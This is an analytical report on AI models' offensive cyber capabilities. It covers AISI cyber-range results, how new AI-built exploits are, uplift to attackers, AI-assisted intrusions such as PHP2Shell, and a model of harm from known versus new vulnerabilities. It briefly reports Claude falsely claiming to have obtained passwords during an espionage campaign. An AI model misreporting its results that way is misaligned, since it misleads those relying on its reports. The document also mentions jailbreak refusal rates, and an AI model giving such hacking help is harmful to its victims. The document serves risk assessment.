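One of them, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended company network with a planted route of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A later version completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a range that simulates an industrial control system in 3 of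 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be luck, but no model had solved the industrial range before.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run.

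| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are better evidence than three in ten. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of solving the range in all twelve attempts.

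Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of these results. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders and responding to them. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no real users, so an attacker had fewer places to get lost but also fewer people to trick. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the public versions would perform differently.

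The lack of defenders is the most important limitation of these tests. In The Last Ones, a model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so it could keep trying until something worked. On a network with alert staff, the first failed attempt that set off an alarm might end the attack. The tests therefore measure whether a model can find a way through a network, but not whether it can do so unnoticed. AISI plans to add active monitoring, and to test separately how well models break in from outside and how well they move around once inside.

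### Known techniques and new assemblies

In *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, the security researcher Mathias Payer argues that models learned to build exploits from published material, including research papers, conference talks and the many write-ups people post after hacking competitions. He also stresses feedback, since an agent can test an exploit, see how it fails and gradually improve it, whereas the chatbots of 2025 mostly produced bug reports that nobody could confirm.

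Carlini and colleagues largely agree. They call exploit writing "a mostly mechanical process" of combining well-understood techniques, and add that most human attackers don't invent techniques either. In their view, the flaws that Mythos Preview found and the ways it combined them are new. Most of its exploits are therefore new combinations on the four levels of novelty.

If the models' main advantages are stored knowledge and the ability to keep working through tedious steps, defences that only make an attack tedious should fail before those that block it outright. Payer and Anthropic both expect this, but neither has tested it by running the same exploits against each kind of defence.

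One case from ExploitBench is harder to explain by published material. The public exploits for an old V8 flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Lee, who co-designed the benchmark, had privately discussed the same plan with the author of an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information about the technique. If he is right, the model could not have retrieved the plan. The plan might count as a new technique under the strictest of the four levels, though it is narrow and an expert had already thought of it.

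AISI reports something similar from Zero Energy. The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges and described as "original and experimental security research". Experiments can lead to a familiar weakness as easily as to a new one, so this doesn't show how new the models' methods were. But a system that only replayed written procedures would have had trouble with a network that nobody had written one for.

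Exploit building therefore seems to draw on all three ways of working. The techniques come mostly from published sources, and testing and retrying make up for many mistakes. The model still has to work out which techniques fit a particular flaw, and published sources help least with that.

### What people without security training can do

Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find flaws that would let an attacker run code on another machine. They left it running overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. Expert testers told Anthropic that they would have needed weeks to write some of the other exploits that the model wrote in hours.

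The report is an anecdote, with no count of the nights that produced nothing and no comparison group that tried the same task without the model. But a person with no security training would almost certainly fail to build such an exploit in one night using a search engine, even though the techniques are public. The report is therefore good evidence that the model provides uplift at this step, though it is poor evidence of how much a typical beginner would get.

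Anthropic's engineers are also unusual beginners. They can set up a test machine, run an agent on it and understand an error message. They also had an unreleased model and colleagues who build scaffolds for this purpose. The reporter who found a WordPress flaw in six hours using free models is closer to an ordinary beginner, but an attacker must also turn the flaw into a working attack.

Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports, however, that early users at security companies found the models worked best alongside experienced researchers. Palo Alto Networks found that about 30% of the bug reports on its products were false, though the rate fell as it gave the model more information about its systems. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, judged that Mythos Preview was not as good at validating exploits as at reading source code.

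These companies needed more from the models than a criminal would. A company needs expertise to decide which of its hundreds of reports are real and which to fix first. An attacker needs only one working exploit and can throw the rest away. Even a beginner can test an exploit by running it on a test machine, without understanding how it works. Once a model can build exploits, an attacker no longer needs some of the expertise required to use a bug report.

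Safeguards are another obstacle for the public. OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still did not refuse about one in twelve. Cheng and colleagues expected in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months, and some of those may have weaker safeguards or none.

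A beginner with a working exploit still has to choose a victim, deliver the exploit, avoid detection and gain something from the attack. Lee Klarich, the chief product officer of Palo Alto Networks, told Axios that attackers already understand this kind of work and won't need as long to learn the new tools. Skilled criminals are therefore likely to benefit sooner than beginners, because they know what to do after the first break-in and the model saves them weeks of work on the part that used to be slow.

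## Comparing new vulnerabilities with known methods in real attacks

The dominance claim is that most misuse uplift has come from known procedures. It concerns what attackers have gained in real break-ins, so tests of exploit building can't settle it.

### How break-ins begin

Every year the US telecoms company Verizon studies data breaches from its own and other organisations' records. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Passwork, which sells password software. Verizon (2026) announced that attackers had started 31% of breaches by exploiting a vulnerability, the first time in the study's 19 years that this method had overtaken stolen passwords and other login details. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, the previous year's share was 20%, compared with 22% for stolen logins and 16% for phishing (tricking people with fake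 messages).

About seven in ten breaches therefore did not begin with a software vulnerability. AI can help attackers with those breaches too, for example by writing a convincing fake message, and all such help counts as uplift through known methods.

The 31% includes both known vulnerabilities and zero-days. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame the rise more on organisations falling behind with updates than on AI, although they expect newer models to make the problem worse. *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), by Tenable, a security company that contributed to the study, also describes slower patching. Organisations can only fall behind on updates that exist, so this explanation applies mainly to known vulnerabilities.

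According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the breaches happened between November 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the study is a baseline from before models became good at building exploits.

Google counts as zero-days only flaws that attackers used before a fix was public. Charrier and colleagues found 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and think the number is settling between 60 and 100 a year. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, Google could tell who had used 42 of the 90. Commercial spyware vendors had definitely or probably used 18 of those.

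The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, including zero-days and flaws that attackers first used after a fix came out. Like Google's count, it lists flaws rather than victims, so a flaw that a spyware company uses on a dozen phones counts the same as one that criminals use against thousands of companies. Verizon counts breaches, but its headline figure doesn't show which flaws were new. Combining the three sources wouldn't give the share of harm that comes from zero-days.

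### Attackers who used AI

In October 2026 the security company Dream described an intrusion by a suspected China-linked group. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), the group used an AI-assisted chain of exploits to take full control of 25 servers. It then targeted Active Directory, the system that manages user accounts, in a US government environment.

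The chain began with PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP. Greig (2026) explains in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that these flaws let the attackers run commands on a firewall but not fully control it, so the attackers added a Linux flaw. Dream recovered an exploit tailored to that brand of firewall, with settings for different versions. Security researchers had already reported the PHP flaws, so the AI seems to have helped adapt and combine exploits, not discover the PHP flaws.

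The same month, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported an attack on a European government agency. Within two hours of breaking in, the intruder had reached password records and the secrets behind two-factor authentication. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that Unit 42 suspected an AI agent, partly because the intruder's commands printed a labelled heading before each block of results, which would make the output easy for a model to read. People who write scripts also print headings, so this is suggestive at best. Unit 42 first said that the intruder had come in through the PHP flaws, then withdrew the claim because it couldn't confirm it. The intruder's steps after the break-in were standard.

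The best candidate for a new vulnerability is from May 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes a criminal group with an exploit for a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page. The exploit got around two-factor authentication, and the group planned to use it on a large scale. Google told the developers, who fixed the flaw.

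SecurityBrief UK lists the clues that led Google to think the group had used AI, though not Mythos. The code had tutorial-style comments, an unusually tidy structure and an invented severity score. These clues are good evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because someone could have found it by hand and then asked a model to write the code.

The exploit would also have been less useful than the word "zero-day" suggests, because it worked only for an attacker who already had a valid password, and mistakes in the code probably made it less likely to work. Some headlines credited Google with stopping the attack, but in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google wrote only that its discovery "may have prevented" it.

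The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that, according to the same Google research, groups backed by China, North Korea and Russia had used AI, including to research vulnerabilities. Such research can mean looking for new flaws or studying published ones.

The espionage case Anthropic reported in November 2025 is the clearest example of an attack using known methods. Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. The group relied overwhelmingly on public security-testing tools. Claude also wrote exploit code for weaknesses it found in the targets' systems, but it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.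 The main gain was speed and saved labour, because one small team could run many intrusions at once.

Only the May case involves a zero-day that attackers used AI to exploit, and that attack may never have succeeded. But these are the cases defenders noticed, and they noticed the May exploit partly because the attackers left the model's comments in the code.

### Adding up the uplift

The number of cases doesn't settle the dominance claim, because a few attacks can do most of the harm. Total uplift is the sum of two parts:

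U = U_known + U_new

U_known is the extra harm that AI makes possible through known methods, and U_new is the extra harm it makes possible through new vulnerabilities. Each is the number of extra successful attacks multiplied by their average harm, not counting attacks that would have happened without AI. An attack that needs both a stolen password and a new flaw, as the one in May did, belongs to U_new because it would have failed without the flaw.

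All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Extra break-ins because of AI | Average harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known methods | 990 | $100,000 | $99 million |
| New vulnerabilities | 10 | $20 million | $200 million |

In this example, new vulnerabilities account for 1% of the extra break-ins but 67% of the extra harm. An investigator who counted only break-ins would wrongly accept the dominance claim.

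The break-even point is easy to work out. Let s be the share of extra break-ins that use new vulnerabilities, and r the number of times more harm each of them does on average. New vulnerabilities do most of the harm when

r > (1 − s) / s

| Share of break-ins that use new vulnerabilities | How many times more harmful each must be |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

A ratio of 99 is possible because a zero-day in widely used software works even against organisations that install every update, and an attacker can use it on thousands of them before anyone notices. But many zero-days have a far lower ratio. The exploit from May needed a password for every target, so the group could have attacked only the organisations whose passwords it already had.

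The result also depends on what would have happened without AI. Suppose a state's own researchers would have found the flaws for eight of the ten break-ins. The total damage is the same as before, but AI would add only two break-ins, worth $40 million, so known methods would be responsible for 71% of the uplift.

Luck also matters a great deal when the total depends on ten large events. If only four of the ten had happened, new vulnerabilities would have caused $80 million of harm and known methods would be ahead again. A quiet year or a single disastrous attack is therefore weak evidence about the dominance claim, though repeated disastrous attacks would be stronger evidence against it.

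### The PHP flaws and what happened after the fix

The sum works only if an investigator can assign each attack to one of the two parts. This is difficult because publishing a fix turns a zero-day into a known recipe against everyone who hasn't installed it.

The two PHP flaws of October 2026 went through this change in public within days. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains both flaws. In one, a request that ran out of memory at the wrong moment could leave behind half-finished data that PHP would later treat as valid. In the other, a fatal error could leave PHP holding a reference to memory that belonged to an earlier request. The next request handled by the same worker process could then use that memory, which is a use-after-free error.

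Under the right conditions, an outsider without a password could use either flaw to run code on the server.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of the memory problem |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately report its root cause, and Calif's report shows that an outsider can run code |
| 17 October | Observers record the first attempted attacks |
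| 20 October | The flaws' CVE numbers start to circulate online |
| 21 October | PHP publishes the fix, a day earlier than planned |
| 26 October | A researcher reports 35 successful attacks on decoy servers |
| 29 October | Greig reports at least six successful exploitations seen by the security firm GreyNoise, and Dream's account of 25 captured servers |
| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete earlier fix |

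#### Who found the flaws

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. The PHP Foundation's account gives people a larger role. A developer saw the first signs of the flaws in 2024 while fixing a different problem that human auditors had reported. The security team suspected that an attack was possible but knew of no way to carry one out, and couldn't agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software. The Foundation called the resulting delay "a structural failure".

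The August reports supplied the missing proof. They came during a wave of audits that used AI tools, but Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, notes that Calif credited another researcher with the initial discovery and the exploit. The published accounts don't show how much of the work a model did. An AI system that turns a neglected suspicion into a demonstrated attack makes an important contribution, even though someone had already suspected the flaw.

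#### How the secret got out

By 11 August the flaws were no longer zero-days in the strict sense, because the developers knew about them, but they weren't known vulnerabilities either, because nobody had published them. According to the Foundation, Calif later accidentally published a video of its exploit working, and copies kept circulating after Calif deleted it. Early on 21 October the software company Chainguard released the fix to its own customers before everyone else could get it. The Foundation complained that any attacker could now study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

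The attempts on 17 October are harder to explain, because they came before the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates them four days before the fix and reports that mass activity began shortly after it. Somebody may have found the flaws independently or learned of them from the companies that had received the patch in advance. The attempts may not have succeeded, but if any did before 21 October, the flaws would count as zero-days used by attackers under Google's definition.

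#### Attempts and successes

*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws by 22 October, but that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen none succeed. Many organisations, including Japanese banks, had meanwhile taken their websites offline as a precaution, so the flaws did damage before anyone had confirmed a break-in.

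Researchers measured the attacks with decoy servers, which they leave open on purpose to watch what attackers do. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gives two sets of results from 26 October. A laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, 171 of which had moved on from probing to sending code. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded the 35 successful attacks, each with evidence linking an attacker's request to a program it had started on the server.

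Karimi had made the decoys easy to attack by running a single worker on each, so every request went to the same process. On a busy site with many workers, an attacker's second request may well reach a different process, and the attack on leftover memory would fail. The 35 successes show that the exploits worked, but not that they would work on an ordinary website. The Hacker News' *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Two PHP2Shell Flaws Enabling Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports that CISA added both flaws to its catalogue after these tests, so an entry there reveals little about the number of victims.

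Trail of Bits had a better exploit but kept it private. Its head, Dan Guido, described it as "production-grade" and said it worked on standard set-ups under load. Attackers had the code of the fix and several unreliable public attempts, so the published recipe lacked the hardest step, making the exploit reliable. A model that could supply that step would help attackers a lot in exploiting a known vulnerability, and the leading models had been getting much better at this kind of exploit building.

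#### Those who can't update

The fix covered PHP 8.2 and later, and the project no longer updates older versions. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 (15%) used versions that no longer receive fixes. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch. The 15% is a share of all the PHP addresses found and covers only servers that reveal their version, while the Talos estimate is a share of vulnerable systems.

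The Hacker News reports that the security company CYFIRMA found a suspected North Korean campaign that used 21 hijacked machines to scan slowly through 216 servers whose owners had not fully protected them. CYFIRMA had only moderate confidence in the link to North Korea. The methods it described did not require AI.

*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that one of the new fixes completed an earlier, incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Organisations that had updated promptly in October therefore had to update again.

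#### Which part of the sum the attacks belong to

An investigator could classify attacks by whether the flaw was already known on the day of the attack. Nearly all the PHP attacks would then count as known methods, since they came after 21 October. Or the investigator could classify them by what made them possible, which in this case was a new discovery.

The choice of rule can decide the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI system finds a flaw nobody else would have found, and criminals use it in five break-ins before the fix and 200 after it, each costing $200,000. The first rule counts the 200 later break-ins under known methods, which is $40 million of the $41 million in losses, or 98%. The second counts all the losses under new vulnerabilities, because none of the 205 break-ins would have happened without the discovery. The first rule can therefore make the dominance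 claim nearly true if attackers are slow to use the flaw and users are even slower to install the fix.

For PHP, though, most of the discovery happened on the defenders' side, and the developers had already seen signs of the problem. The attacks after the fix are better described as harm from disclosure than as uplift that AI gave to attackers. They should be compared with the harm that would have followed if an attacker had found a reliable exploit first. That harm can't be measured, but it could have been much larger, because no website could have installed a fix.

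By 3 December people were asking whether the alarm had been an overreaction, and Irei (2026) put the same question to the security industry in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. The small number of confirmed break-ins doesn't answer it, because although the flaws were hard to exploit, thousands of people also spent that week patching servers and taking them offline, and nobody knows how many attacks that prevented.

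### Whether attackers gain something new

The evidence so far better supports the view that AI mainly makes it easier to do what well-funded attackers could already do. Most breaches don't begin with a software flaw, and slow patching explains much of the recent rise in those that do. The Chinese group in the case Anthropic reported used public tools. States and spyware companies had zero-days long before language models could help, and the number they used each year was fairly stable through 2025. Human attackers also relied heavily on variants of known flaws, so a model that finds variants does with less effort what skilled people already did.

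John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, disagrees. He said after the discovery in May that the AI vulnerability race has "already begun", and that for every zero-day traced to AI there were probably many more. He gave no count, and his company sells security services. But he is right that defenders can miss such cases, because an exploit looks much like any other once a group deletes the model's comments.

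The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what cheapness does. Suppose a working zero-day exploit costs $500,000 in expert labour. A state pays this, while a criminal group that expects to earn $100,000 from it does not. If AI brings the cost down to $20,000, the state saves money and attacks the same targets as before. The criminal group, which would have done nothing, now attacks. Calling AI merely a cheaper way of doing old things is accurate for the state and badly misleading about the criminals. (The prices are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever the cost falls from above an attacker's expected gain to below it.)

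The group that Google caught in May fits this pattern, since it was criminal and wanted to use its exploit widely. Its exploit had errors and needed stolen passwords, so the case doesn't yet show a beginner doing what previously only states could do. The overnight exploits by Anthropic's engineers come closer, but they were developed in a company's test environment.

AI also makes it easier for defenders to find flaws. Defenders found the PHP flaws and the exploit from May, and a flaw they fix first is much less useful to an attacker. This advantage depends on people installing the fix, and if Talos is right, about half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never have one. For the owners of those systems, a defender's discovery can be worse than no discovery, because attackers can learn from it where to look.

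Google's count for 2026 will be the first to cover a period in which attackers could have had models as strong as Mythos Preview. A rise well above 100 would count against the dominance claim, especially if criminals, rather than states or spyware companies, accounted for most of it. A steady count would be weaker evidence for the claim, because the count leaves out zero-days that nobody has noticed.
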